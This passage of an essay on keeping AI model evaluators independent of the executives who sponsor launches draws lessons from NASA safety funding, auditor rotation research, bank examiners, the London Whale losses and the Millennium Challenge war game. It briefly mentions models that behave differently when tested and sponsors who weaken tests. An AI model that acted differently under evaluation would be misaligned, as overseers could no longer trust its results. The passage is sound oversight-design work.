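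NASA adopted the idea slowly and then altered it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *A Look Ahead* (2003), a later part of the same report, called for a detailed plan before the shuttle flew again and for annual progress reports to Congress. In January 2004 the Task Group (2004) monitoring NASA's response found that the technical authority was still being planned. NASA later set one up under its chief engineer, independent of the programmes in organisation and funding. About a year later, under a new administrator, NASA redesigned it to work through the engineering organisations at its field centres. This brought the authority closer to people who knew the hardware, but also to managers whose centres depended on the programmes for work.

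NASA also created an engineering and safety centre to do independent technical reviews. It gave the centre a separate chain of command for engineers and placed its funding under the head of safety at headquarters, according to a NASA document on the centre's role.

The United Nations had a similar problem because its internal auditors relied partly on money from the bodies they audited. GAO's *United Nations* (2006) concluded that this funding impeded their independence. The UN then created a committee to review the auditors' budgets and work plans, but such a committee can identify an underfunded audit without having money to fund it. In 2011, GAO found that some of the funding arrangements still impeded the auditors' independence.

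### What central control costs

When NASA refused GAO's advice in 1990, it argued that project managers might take less responsibility for safety if another office paid for it, and that safety staff would have less contact with the projects. It also thought that competing for money made safety offices defend their priorities, and that a central budget would need many more administrators.

GAO replied that managers should keep paying for the safety work within their own projects, and that only the oversight of that work needed separate money. In an AI company, developers would likewise keep paying to test their models during development, and the pool would pay for the evaluations used to decide whether a model can launch. GAO also doubted that administration would be a burden, since the safety offices' budgets were only about 1% of NASA's research and development spending.

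Most of the field centres favoured central funding, according to Johnson's safety director. The exception was the Goddard Space Flight Center, where programmes already paid a levy towards general safety work and bought some services directly. Goddard's managers reported no funding problems and did not feel that project money limited their independence. The levy may have worked well, or the managers may have grown used to an arrangement that an outsider would question.

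Central assignment can also be slow. A researcher who wants to know whether a new safeguard works may get an answer from a friendly tester the same afternoon, while a central office would take a week to assign someone who then has to learn the system. If the wait is too long, sponsors will run informal tests, and the board may never hear the results. A company could let sponsors buy these exploratory tests freely, as long as nobody can use them to approve a launch and the central team can read the results. For systems that take a long time to learn, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning evaluators for more than a year.

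### A charter for several sponsors

Rivalry between sponsors doesn't reliably protect evaluators, as the economic models of competing sponsors showed, so the sponsors need common rules. A charter for the fictional company could fit on one page:

- Every model that ships goes through the same minimum tests, which the board committee approves each year.
- Before testing starts, the team records the thresholds, the number of attempts and the conditions for a retest. Nobody changes them after seeing a result.
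- Any sponsor can add a test. No sponsor can remove, shorten or postpone a minimum test.
- All requests go into one queue that everyone in the company can read. It lists who asked for what, and why any request moved up.
- One named arbiter settles disputes within two working days and explains each decision in writing.

These rules also apply to the head of the safety framework, who can require the tests the framework names but can't limit the team to those tests.

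Even the right to add tests needs limits. Suppose a model fails one of three minimum tests, and the head of product adds seven easy ones that it passes. A summary could then truthfully say that the model passed nine tests out of ten. The report should give the results of the minimum tests separately. Added tests should also run after the minimum tests, using computing power from the sponsor who requested them. Otherwise, a sponsor could delay the minimum tests by filling the queue.

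Fixed thresholds should not stop testers from following up on unexpected behavior. If a model does something alarming that the tests weren't designed to detect, the team can report it as an extra finding. The team will also sometimes need to repeat a test because equipment failed. To prevent retests from being used to get a preferred result, the arbiter can ask for evidence of the fault and require the report to include both results.

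A queue that everyone can read makes favouritism easier to see, though the details of surprise security tests have to stay hidden until the tests are over. The arbiter still has to decide whether an urgent request deserves to jump ahead. The arbiter should gain nothing from an early launch, which rules out all three sponsors.

Giving one person this power also has risks. At Johnson, a single official represented the field centre, the shuttle programme and the headquarters safety office at critical points, so he reviewed his own activities before launches. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the position a single point of failure. The fictional company's arbiter should have no other role in the launch and no power to waive a minimum test. The evaluation lead should be able to appeal to the board committee.

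The charter also has to reserve processors and time for testers, because money is of little use to them when every processor is booked for training. Suppose the minimum tests include a hundred attempts on each of ten practice networks, and each attempt takes five hours. With enough processors for 20 attempts at once, the team needs 250 hours, or about ten days. With half as many processors, it needs three weeks, which is half the time left before launch. If training jobs can interrupt the tests, it may need longer. A levy in processor hours, scheduled at times that research can't take back, would protect the team better than a levy of the same value in dollars.

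Reserved processors don't help if the model arrives late. The charter could say that the testing period starts when the team receives the version that will ship, so that handing it over a week late delays the launch by a week. The sponsor who caused the delay would then have to explain it to customers, and the testers would not have to fit three weeks of work into two.

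## Rotation, fixed terms and cooling-off periods

Evaluators can grow close to the people whose models they review year after year, even with a common set of tests and a fair queue. Organisations try to limit this by controlling how long evaluators stay in a job and where they go next. People often use the word "rotation" for five rules that work quite differently.

In the fictional AI company, the lead could rotate testers among sponsors, so that whoever reviewed the head of product's last release works for the head of research next. The company could also limit everyone to four years on the evaluation team. It could guarantee each tester a fixed term, during which nobody may move them out. It could require a cooling-off period, so that a tester who has just evaluated the coding agent must wait a year before joining the team that builds it. If the company buys evaluations from an outside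 firm, it could replace the firm.

| Rule | Form of capture it addresses | Knowledge it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating evaluators among sponsors | Friendship with one sponsor and a habit of accepting its explanations | How that sponsor's systems work and where they failed before |
| Limiting years on the team | Loyalty to colleagues across the company and reluctance to reopen one's own old judgements | Skill in evaluation that took years to build |
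| Guaranteeing a fixed term | Fear of losing the post after an unwelcome report | None, though the company may be stuck with a weak evaluator |
| Requiring a cooling-off period | Hope of a job with the sponsor, or loyalty to a former team | Recent first-hand experience of the system |
| Replacing the whole provider | The provider's wish to keep a client, and blind spots its staff share | Nearly everything the provider did not write down |

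Evaluators can be guaranteed a fixed term and required to leave when it ends, and the two rules work well together. The US Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office, serves a 15-year term that can't be renewed. If it could be, the holder would have a reason to please whoever decides on renewal.

Rotation also has to follow a schedule that managers can't adjust, or they can use it to punish critics. Bakke and Rowe (2026), in *When Reporting Internal Control Problems Costs Audit Partners*, tracked partners at American accounting firms who had formally reported that a client's financial controls were inadequate. These partners were more likely than others to be moved to different clients, which a firm could describe as ordinary rotation, and they tended to end up with lower fees and less prestigious work. The effect was stronger when the client was important to the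 firm's income.

### Rules for company auditors

Financial auditing has the most detailed rules. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 cut the time a lead partner may spend on one client from seven years to five, and lengthened the cooling-off period before the partner can return from two years to five (Litt, Sharma and colleagues, 2014, *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality*). The accounting firm itself can keep the client indefinitely. In 2011, the American audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, raised the idea of requiring companies to change firms, but it later dropped it. The act also bars a firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm during the previous year.

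The European Union goes further. Since 2016, listed companies, banks and insurers have had to change their audit firm after ten years. Member states can extend this to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to tender, or to 24 if two firms audit it jointly. The old firm cannot audit the company again for four years. The main audit partners must rotate after seven years at most and cannot return for three. A partner must wait two years after leaving the audit before taking a senior management post at the client.

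### What happens when the partner changes

The most encouraging evidence for rotation comes from China, where researchers could see the corrections that auditors made to companies' accounts before publication, which are usually confidential elsewhere. *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) found that these corrections were significantly more frequent in a departing partner's final year and in the new partner's first year. New partners may notice problems their predecessors had stopped seeing, while departing partners have a reason to be more careful because a successor will soon review their work.

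More adjustments could also mean that companies submitted worse accounts in those years, although it is hard to see why they would do so just when a partner was about to be replaced. The improvement is also limited in practice because it came around the handover, which would be about two years in every five under a five-year limit.

American studies are less favourable to rotation. Litt and colleagues found that financial reporting was worse in a new partner's first two years than in the old partner's last two, especially at larger clients. The problems seemed concentrated in the first year at the Big Four firms but lasted at least three years at smaller firms. The names of American audit partners were not public at the time, so the researchers had to infer when partners had changed.

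Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2020), in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, used better data, obtained from the regulator, for 2008 to 2014. They found no evidence that audit quality declined over a partner's tenure, and little sign that a new partner brought a fresh look. After a rotation, audits took more hours and earned lower fees, but both changes reversed over the new partner's tenure. Some firms had the incoming partner "shadow" the outgoing one beforehand, which may have reduced the disruption but may also have passed on the old partner's assumptions. These results count against the idea that partners steadily become less rigorous over five years. They can't show what would happen over ten or twenty, because the law already prevented such long tenures.

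*Audit effort affected by partner rotation and board inspections, study finds* (Niccum, 2021) reports research by Amanda Winn at the University of Kansas in which experienced auditors reduced their effort before a mandatory rotation and increased it when a regulator was likely to inspect the audit. This contradicts the Chinese result that departing auditors work harder, unless the two groups expected different things of their successors. Auditors have more reason to fix old mistakes if they think a successor will find and report them. If this explanation is right, rotation works partly because the successor checks earlier work, and a company that rotates evaluators without having the new one do this would lose much of the benefit.

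The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) describes an experiment that randomly assigned participants to rotate or stay put, and recorded how often managers lied and how often auditors believed them. Rotation made auditors more or less sceptical depending on how they framed their task. A company that already trains its evaluators to be suspicious therefore can't assume that rotation will make them more so.

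A cooling-off period can fail if the reviewer returns when it ends. According to *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?*, partners who returned to a former client after the required gap tended to treat it more favourably than partners in cases without a return. Clients were also more likely to get their old partner back if they had faced larger audit adjustments just before the gap ended. A client with a strict replacement apparently had a reason to want its old partner back, and bringing that partner back is a slow way to shop for a favourable audit. An AI company could prevent this by never letting a lead reviewer return to the same product.

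### Internal audit as a training post

Many companies hire promising people into internal audit, or move them there from other departments, and promote them into management after a few years. Messier, Reynolds and colleagues (2011), in *The Effect of Using the Internal Audit Function*, reported that over half of companies with internal auditors did this. The practice produces regular turnover, but it isn't meant to protect independence, and the auditors spend their time checking people who may soon be their bosses.

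External auditors can save work by relying on a company's internal audit. Messier and colleagues found that companies that used internal audit as a training post paid their external auditors higher fees. In an experiment, external auditors judged the internal auditors at such companies to be less objective, though no less competent. The study measures what outsiders think of these internal auditors, so it can't show that the internal auditors' judgement is worse.

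In *Rotational Internal Audit Programs and Financial Reporting Quality*, Christ, Masli and colleagues (2015) interviewed 11 heads of internal audit and two audit committee chairmen about how rotation might affect a company's financial reporting, then tested the resulting ideas on company data. Companies that rotated staff through internal audit had significantly lower-quality financial reporting. The difference was smaller where internal audit had stable leadership or supervision, oversight by the audit committee, or direction from management. Companies chose their own staffing models, so those that rotated staff may also differ in ways the data did not capture. The importance of stable leadership does suggest that lost knowledge is part of the problem, because an experienced head can correct a beginner's mistakes.

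Experiments with internal auditors come closer to measuring their judgement. Rose, Rose and Norman, in *Is the objectivity of internal audit compromised* (2013), asked 74 of them how far they would resist managers who wanted to book revenue aggressively. Those who expected to move into senior management were less objective. Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Interaction Effect of Management Training Ground*, gave 79 experienced auditors a case in which management wanted a large investment and the audit committee did not. Auditors whose post was training for management gave risk assessments closer to what management wanted when they reported to management than when they reported to the committee. For career auditors, the reporting line made no significant difference. This suggests that reporting to the board protects evaluators most when they hope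 for a job in management.

However, auditors in a training post also recommended the investment more favourably overall. Both groups of auditors unexpectedly gave more favourable recommendations to the committee than to management. Like the earlier experiments on reporting lines, this second finding is a reason not to assume that a board gets franker advice than management does.

Other results limit the case against training posts. *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships* (Chacko, 2020), an experiment with auditors in the United States and India, found no significant difference in how trainees and career auditors judged the risk of fraud or weak controls. *Do Management Training Grounds Reduce Internal Auditor Objectivity and External Auditor Reliance?* (Suh, Masli and Sweeney, 2020) found that external auditors relied less on internal auditors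 in training posts, except at family firms.

Training posts can also make findings more influential. Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues (2018), in *The Value to Management of Using the Internal Audit Function*, surveyed 355 heads of internal audit, who thought senior managers were more likely to act on recommendations from future managers than from career auditors. Two experiments with executives supported this and suggested that executives saw the future managers as having more natural ability. An evaluation team seen as a career dead end may be independent but have trouble getting managers to act on its findings.

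The head of internal audit needs stricter rules than the staff, particularly if the head is on temporary rotation from the finance department. FM magazine's *Rotation model presents a challenge to internal audit independence* lists safeguards from the Institute of Internal Auditors. The audit committee should help choose and assess the head, and look closely at how internal audit covers the department the head came from and expects to return to. If possible, the head should report to someone outside that department.

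### Bank examiners who take turns

State-chartered banks in the United States offer a rare chance to compare two evaluators on the same subject. Each bank has a state regulator and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). A 1994 law led the regulators to take turns so that banks would not face two examinations a year. They swap every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks, provided the bank was healthy at its last examination. Each examination ends with a rating from 1, the best, to 5, based on the bank's capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and exposure to market risk.

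Banks normally choose their regulators, so a lenient regulator might attract weaker banks. The fixed schedule removes this problem because it sets which regulator examines a bank next, regardless of the bank's condition. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this schedule to compare state and federal ratings of the same banks from 1996 to 2010.

Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades, and 69% of those that took a bank to a rating of 3 or worse, but only 45% of the upgrades. Average ratings therefore got worse when federal examiners came and partly recovered when state examiners returned. The gap between federal and state examiners was widest for management quality, the rating that leaves most to the examiner's discretion.

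Agarwal and colleagues found that stricter federal supervision led banks to report more bad loans and lower profits and to hold more capital. Some of these changes began before the federal examiners arrived, which suggests that banks prepared for a tougher inspection. A sponsor at an AI company who knew when a strict reviewer's turn would come could do the same, or could rush a launch through while a lenient reviewer was still in charge.

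States with especially lenient regulators had more bank failures, and banks with a wide gap between their state and federal ratings were more likely to fail later. These outcomes are better evidence that the federal examiners were right than their strictness alone. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that leniency probably delayed corrections. They also found alternation considerably more lenient than the earlier system, in which both regulators, including the tougher one, oversaw a bank in every period.

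State examiners were more lenient where local unemployment was high, apparently because state regulators cared about the local economy, and where regulators were short of money and skilled staff. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the examiners were hoping for jobs at the banks, so a cooling-off period would have done little to reduce the leniency.

The two agencies stayed in place throughout, so the study can't show how an individual examiner changes over the years. Alternation revealed the state examiners' leniency but didn't make them stricter. An AI company could learn something similar by rotating its lead reviewers, but it would learn slowly. With four releases a year and three lead reviewers, each would handle only four evaluations in three years, too few to tell a lenient reviewer from one who happened to get safe models. Having two reviewers score the same evidence separately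 would reveal a difference much sooner.

Rotation also adds noise when evaluators have different standards. Agarwal, Morais and Seru later studied disagreement between bank examiners and traced much of it to their subjective views of management, which made up half of the average rating. A simple formula predicted banks' health less well than examiners using their discretion, but moderate limits on that discretion could make ratings more informative and less noisy. AI evaluation teams that rotate reviewers could similarly use a shared scoring guide to limit how much one person's impression affects the result.

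### Short tours in the military

American military officers typically change posts every two or three years. This makes it hard for them to form a lasting loyalty to any one programme, but it also means that a member of a red team may leave soon after learning how a headquarters makes decisions. Their commanders move too, and the Defense Science Board, noting that leaders in the Department of Defense tend to have short tenures, saw red teams as a hedge against their inexperience. A red team whose members leave just as quickly can't do much to make up for that inexperience, and a new commander may inherit a critique that nobody in the headquarters can still explain.

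The missile-defence countermeasures programme, in which young engineers built devices to defeat American defences, used an entirely new team for each mission. It began after a Defense Science Board task force worried in 1992 that the missile-defence organisation was neglecting simple countermeasures. Each team had about half a dozen members and worked at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico. The programme deliberately chose people without special knowledge of countermeasures, which protected them from the habits and loyalties of missile-defence specialists.

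High turnover may help explain why the programme had no clear effect on missile defence, because participants who had moved on could not follow up on their findings. The Defense Science Board did not blame turnover, though. Another possible explanation is that red teams designing countermeasures typically had little contact with the people building the defences, and their results influenced the design less than threats based on intelligence did. The Navy's submarine security programme lasted far longer than any one tour, but it had so many other advantages that comparing the two programmes can't show how much continuity mattered.

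### Choosing the length of a tour

A simple model shows the trade-off between skill and independence. Suppose an evaluator's skill after *t* years in a post is 1 − e⁻ᵗ, which starts at zero, reaches 63% after one year and approaches 100%. Retained independence is e⁻⁰·²ᵗ, which starts at 100% and falls by about 18% a year. If an evaluator is useful only when both skilled and independent, their value at any moment is the product of the two:

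*v*(*t*) = (1 − e⁻ᵗ) × e⁻⁰·²ᵗ

This peaks after about 1.8 years. But a company that ended every tour then would keep replacing experienced people with beginners, so what matters is the average value over the whole tour. For a tour of *T* years, the average is

*A*(*T*) = (1/*T*) × [(1 − e⁻⁰·²ᵀ)/0.2 − (1 − e⁻¹·²ᵀ)/1.2].

It is highest when *T* is about 3.5 years. If skill grows twice as fast, as 1 − e⁻²ᵗ, the best tour is about 2.5 years.

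| Length of tour | Average value | Average value if skill grows twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 2 years | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 2.5 years | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| 3.5 years | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| 5 years | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| 7 years | 0.42 | 0.47 |

The averages change little near the peak. With the slower learning rate, any tour between two and a half and five years comes within 4% of the best result, while a one-year tour falls a third short of it. A company therefore doesn't need to find the perfect length, but it should avoid very short tours for work that takes a long time to learn.

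Every rate in the model is an assumption. If independence faded twice as fast, at e⁻⁰·⁴ᵗ, the best tour would be about 2.3 years. If it didn't fade at all, as the American data on audit partners might suggest for the first five years, there would be no reason to end a tour. The model also treats a fully captured evaluator as worthless, although a skilled one could do harm by producing convincing but misleading reports.

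A company would have to measure how quickly its own evaluators gain skill and how quickly they lose independence. To measure skill, it could plant known flaws in test systems and compare how many are found by evaluators with different lengths of service. To measure independence, it could use back-checks to see whether long-serving evaluators' errors favour the sponsor more often than newcomers' do. The first estimates would be rough, because a small team would need years to collect enough cases and the people who stay longest may differ from those who leave early.

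### Rotating scarce AI specialists

Few people can draw out a model's most dangerous abilities or tell whether it behaves differently when it is being tested, so an AI developer that made all its evaluators leave after three or four years would struggle to replace them. Developers need rules that move evaluators away from particular sponsors while keeping most of their skill in the company.

Staggered terms prevent everyone from leaving at once. If the three alignment testers in the fictional company start their three-year terms a year apart, only one leaves each year, and the two who remain have one and two years of experience, which is 63% and 86% of full skill in the model. The outgoing tester could also train the newcomer for a few months before leaving, much as some accounting firms do. Half a year of training would let the newcomer start with 39% of full skill and would shorten the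 best tour to about two and a quarter years, assuming the newcomer doesn't get close to the sponsor during the training.

Some staff should probably stay permanently. Two of the 12 could maintain the practice networks, the testing code and the records of past evaluations. They would not decide whether a model passes, but they could influence the outcome by choosing which tools the model gets, so other people would have to check their work too.

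A company can change the lead reviewer, who signs the conclusion, much more often than it changes the team's members. It could limit each person to leading two evaluations in a row of any product, and fix the order in advance so that a sponsor can't have a strict reviewer moved. Each new lead should re-examine part of the previous evaluation before starting, since the Chinese auditors may have worked harder because they expected a successor to check their work. With only three sponsors, though, a reviewer will soon work with the same ones again, so rotation will weaken friendships but not end them.

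The company also has to limit testers' moves to the teams they evaluate. For example, it could bar a tester who has just approved the coding agent from joining that agent's team for a year or until other reviewers have evaluated its next release, whichever takes longer. Models change so quickly that a limit based only on time could cover several releases of one product and none of another. Testers could still move to other teams, including research, and take what they have learned with them, which keeps some of the influence that Carcello and colleagues found among future managers.

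People who move from development to evaluation also need a gap before they assess their own work. The Institute of Internal Auditors presumes that auditors lack objectivity if they examine an activity they were responsible for within the past 12 months. For outside auditors of AI developers, Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods both for people who leave the industry to become auditors and for auditors who join it. An engineer who helped train a model could join the evaluation team at once, but should start with models built by others.

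These limits can make it harder to keep testers in a small labour market. A tester who can't take an attractive job on the coding-agent team may leave for a competitor, and California, where many AI developers are based, voids most agreements that would prevent this. Fewer people would leave under a shorter ban, but more testers would be thinking about their next job while writing a report. Whatever the ban's length, testers should have to disclose job talks with a sponsor as soon as the talks begin and hand any evaluation of that sponsor's work to a colleague, because the hope of a job can influence a report long before anyone changes teams.

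## Access to evidence and control over findings

An evaluator with a secure job and no ties to a sponsor can still produce a misleading report if the sponsor decides what evidence the evaluator sees. An accurate report can also have no effect if the sponsor decides what happens to it. A company therefore needs rules for access to evidence and the handling of findings, as well as rules for evaluators.

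### From raw evidence to decision

Suppose the fictional company's new model can break into a defended network. That fact affects the launch only after eight stages, and a sponsor can interfere at any of them.

| Stage | What should happen | What a sponsor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Testers get the model, its logs and records of earlier problems | Narrow it, by withholding the logs or the coding agent |
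| Test design | Testers choose the tasks, tools and number of attempts | Narrow it, by ruling out the methods most likely to work |
| Draft | Testers write down what they saw | Delay it, by asking for more tests before anyone else reads it |
| Factual correction | Developers point out mistakes | Rewrite it, by "correcting" the interpretation as well as the facts |
| Final report | The lead signs the conclusions | Rewrite it, by putting a milder summary on top |
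| Response | The sponsor decides what to do | Ignore it, by accepting the finding and setting no date for a fix |
| Escalation | Someone senior settles what remains in dispute | Delay it, by continuing the discussion until after the launch |
| Record | The company keeps the report and the reasons for its decision | Bury it, by restricting who can read it, as the Pentagon did with its weapon-test reports |

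Small risks at each stage add up. If the finding has a 90% chance of getting through each stage undamaged, and the stages are independent, it has about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of getting through all eight undamaged.

Factual correction is the hardest stage to police, because developers know things that testers don't. If a developer shows that a tester accidentally left the password on one of the practice networks, the tester should change the report. But the argument that practice networks are easier to attack than real ones is an opinion about what the result means, and it belongs in a reply under the developer's name.

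### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its spare deposits, made the trades. They were so large that rivals called the London trader behind them the London Whale. A management task force at the bank published its account in January 2013, and a US Senate subcommittee published a more critical one that March.

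The bank limited the office's risk using a measure called value at risk, an estimate of the loss that the office would exceed on only about one trading day in twenty. In January 2012 the office exceeded its limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over the bank's own limit. Senior executives temporarily raised both limits while they waited for a new model that would lower the estimate.

The office's traders and risk managers thought the old model overstated their risk. A mathematician in the office had built the replacement at the request of his boss, a trader. According to the bank's task force, the mathematician had never built such a model, and the trader urged him to keep up the pressure on the people reviewing the replacement.

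Those reviewers belonged to a separate Model Review Group, which had to approve the model before the office could use it. They accepted only limited testing against past results, partly because the office lacked the data for more. They also knew that staff copied and pasted data into the spreadsheets that ran the model. They approved it on the understanding that the office would automate this process, but the office never finished doing so. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because of the pressure and might have been more willing to overlook these flaws.

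At the end of January the office switched models, and its measured risk fell from $132 million to $66 million although its positions were the same. The switch ended the breach, and the Senate investigators concluded that it also let the office take on much more risk.

The bank later found an arithmetic error in the spreadsheet. To measure how far a rate had moved, the model was supposed to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. For a rate that rose from 100 to 110, the correct figure is 10/105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gave 10/210, or 4.8%. The task force thought this probably halved the model's volatility input, though it could not say how much that lowered the final estimate. In May the bank returned to the old model and raised its published first-quarter average for the office's value at risk from $67 million to $129 million.

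Nobody seems to have planted the error, and a reviewer could have missed it through incompetence, so evidence of capture has to come from how people treated favorable and unfavorable results. A model that suddenly halved the office's reported risk got through review in time to end a breach. Early in 2012, another of the bank's measures projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, which was close to the eventual loss, but a senior risk manager in the office dismissed the number as garbage. In the first four months of the year, the office exceeded its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times, and each time someone explained the breach, raised the limit or let the trading continue.

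The SEC found that JPMorgan Chase did not detect the full first-quarter losses partly because the valuation control group inside its Chief Investment Office, which was supposed to check traders' prices, was ineffective. The bank's *CIO Task Force Update* (July 2012) called the office's "judgment, execution and escalation" poor.

JPMorgan Chase's investigation of itself also had a sponsor. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, pointed out that the task force described its views of the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, as consistent with the conclusions he had already reached. A board committee conducted its own review, with its own lawyers and expert adviser, and agreed with the substance of the task force's report. The bank's *Form 8-K* (2013), which announced both reports, also disclosed that the board had cut Dimon's pay from $23 million to $11.5 million, so the directors held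 him partly responsible. But the public got the internal emails, and a fuller account of how managers had treated the warnings, from the Senate subcommittee, which did not answer to the bank.

Under the board committee's remedies, the board's risk committee would get more systematic reports on model approvals and breaches of significant limits, and nobody could hire or fire the chief risk officer without its agreement. Internal auditors would also examine the risk managers more systematically.

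### What "effective challenge" requires

In guidance from April 2011, nine months before JPMorgan approved its new model, American bank regulators asked banks for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. According to the guidance, this depends on incentives, competence and influence. JPMorgan's reviewers failed to provide it. They had formal influence, since the office needed their approval, but they had little to gain from delaying a model that important people were waiting for, and they lacked the data to test it thoroughly.

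In April 2026 the regulators replaced that guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the idea of effective challenge and says the people who provide it need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about changes. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the revision drops the earlier detail on separate reporting lines, pay and explicit authority to challenge developers. Under the new text, the quality of a review depends on its rigour "rather than on organizational structure".

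The London Whale case gives some support to that change, because JPMorgan's separate review group still approved a bad model. But rigour is hard to judge from outside, while a bank supervisor can check a reporting line in an afternoon. Reviewers also need some protection before they can safely be rigorous about a model their superiors want.

The revision also lets a bank use a model before validation is complete if there is "an urgent business need". The bank should then explain the model's limitations to the relevant people and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. JPMorgan's traders could have claimed such a need in January 2012, when they were over their limit. A company that copied the exception should have someone other than the sponsor decide what is urgent, and should set an expiry date for the permission.

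The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and is not binding. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance also leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly, so a bank has to use its general risk controls to work out how to challenge an AI agent.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

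In July and August 2002 the US military held a $250 million war game to test new ways of fighting. More than 13,500 people took part, some in live manoeuvres and others in linked computer simulations. The American side was called Blue. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, commanded the opposing force, Red.

Early in the Millennium Challenge 2002 war game, Red attacked Blue's fleet with missiles. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare judged from the simulation that the losses included major warships and four amphibious ships. The controllers ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), Van Riper reported that the controllers had based their number on the fewest ships Blue needed to continue.

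The same episode included an honest correction. The simulation had wrongly prevented one of Blue's defensive missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. When the error was found, the naval officer removed every hit by an air-launched missile, which reduced the losses by one ship. The controllers' count was still much lower than the corrected figure.

Van Riper listed other restrictions along with the reasons the controllers gave:

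- Red could not attack while Blue's forces were deploying, because Blue would have had no time to change its orders before the game began.
- Red could not start major attacks at night, because Blue had too few staff to operate around the clock. The controllers revised the night rules twice within days, and one version let Blue start a fight but not Red.
- Red could not have terrorists shoot down a transport aircraft, because the computer running Blue's deployment plan could not stop to include the loss.

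On 29 July the exercise director began sending orders directly to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. Blue was not ready for its planned landings, and the live part of the exercise required Red's forces to be in particular places. Van Riper wrote that after this, Blue no longer faced an enemy that could think and adapt.

General William Kernan, whose command ran the game, defended the restrictions at a Pentagon briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said the opposing force was "freethinking" but "not unconstrained". Controllers can reset a simulated ship in moments, but thousands of real troops had only a short time for the exercise, and the services needed some of their ships and aircraft for operations after the September 11 attacks. Kernan also put forward only two of the four main concepts the game had tested and said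 the others needed more work.

These are reasonable grounds for restarting a game after one side has lost, but not for treating what followed as a test. The Defense Science Board understood that the organisers had promised Red some freedom of action and a record of when and why they restricted it. It concluded that the game was "more demonstration than experiment". Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* reports that the organisers' own review acknowledged the restrictions on free play that ensured Blue's victory. Yet U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* described the event as the "most extensive and realistic assessment" of the command's concepts to date.

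Van Riper had a stake in the argument, since his side had lost, but in his report he treated some restrictions as worse than others. He thought the one-sided news coverage in the game would have only a minor effect on the assessment, the protected deployment a moderate one and the ban on night attacks a significant one. He also said that nobody should draw any conclusion from Blue's success against ballistic missiles, because Blue had fired 67 more future interceptors than it could have owned even if the first deliveries had come a year early.

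When a sponsor limits a test, AI testers could report the limit, the sponsor's reason for it and the conclusions it prevents them from drawing. For instance, if the head of research allows ten attempts on each network instead of a hundred, the testers should state that the results can't rule out an ability that succeeds 5% of the time.

The *Army Times* published Van Riper's criticisms within weeks, but his full report stayed secret. According to the National Security Archive (2024), a researcher requested it in 2013, and the Pentagon released part of it eleven years later, after a review by five agencies. The military had preserved his report, but for 22 years outsiders could not compare it with the official account.

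### The aviation regulator's red team

In the 1990s, the FAA had a small red team that tried to smuggle weapons and fake bombs past airport security. Bogdan Dzakovic, one of its leaders, later told the commission investigating the September 11 attacks that the team had succeeded up to 90% of the time. He said that managers had ordered the team not to write up some of its results and not to return to the worst airports to check for improvement. He also said that the FAA had begun warning airports before tests.

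In October 2001, Dzakovic took his complaint to the US Office of Special Counsel, which handles disclosures by federal employees. The transport department's inspector general investigated and did not confirm all of his allegations. In 2003 the special counsel nevertheless concluded that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the red team, creating a substantial and specific danger to public safety.

Better use of the findings might not have stopped the September 11 hijackers, who relied on short knives and on the crews' training to cooperate. The 90% figure also comes from Dzakovic, and would be more informative with a full list of tests. Still, a test of airport security is valuable mainly when somebody fixes the weaknesses it finds and tests again. A team that couldn't retest an airport couldn't learn whether its findings had changed anything, and its managers faced no results showing that they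 had failed to act.

### Advice, written response, delay and veto

Evaluators can have four kinds of power over a decision.

| Power | What a sponsor has to do | How a sponsor can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| To advise | Receive the finding | Say nothing and carry on |
| To require a written response | Accept or reject the finding and give reasons | Give vague reasons, or promise a fix without a date |
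| To delay | Wait for a fixed period | Wait it out and change nothing |
| To veto | Persuade the evaluator or someone who can overrule the evaluator | Press for approval, or relabel the product so that it needs none |

A written response takes little effort and leaves the decision with the executive. Its main effect is that an executive who has signed a reason for rejecting a finding can't easily claim later never to have seen it. The power to delay is useful when the team needs more time. If the lead in the fictional company can stop the launch for up to ten working days, the team can finish a test or wait for the board committee to meet. JPMorgan's reviewers might have found the spreadsheet error with ten more days, although the office would still have been over its limit and impatient.

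A veto is the strongest formal power reviewers can have, and it also gives others the most reason to pressure them. A trader has no reason to pressure reviewers who can only advise. Because the Model Review Group had a veto, the trader told the mathematician to keep pressuring it.

### Should evaluators be able to stop a launch?

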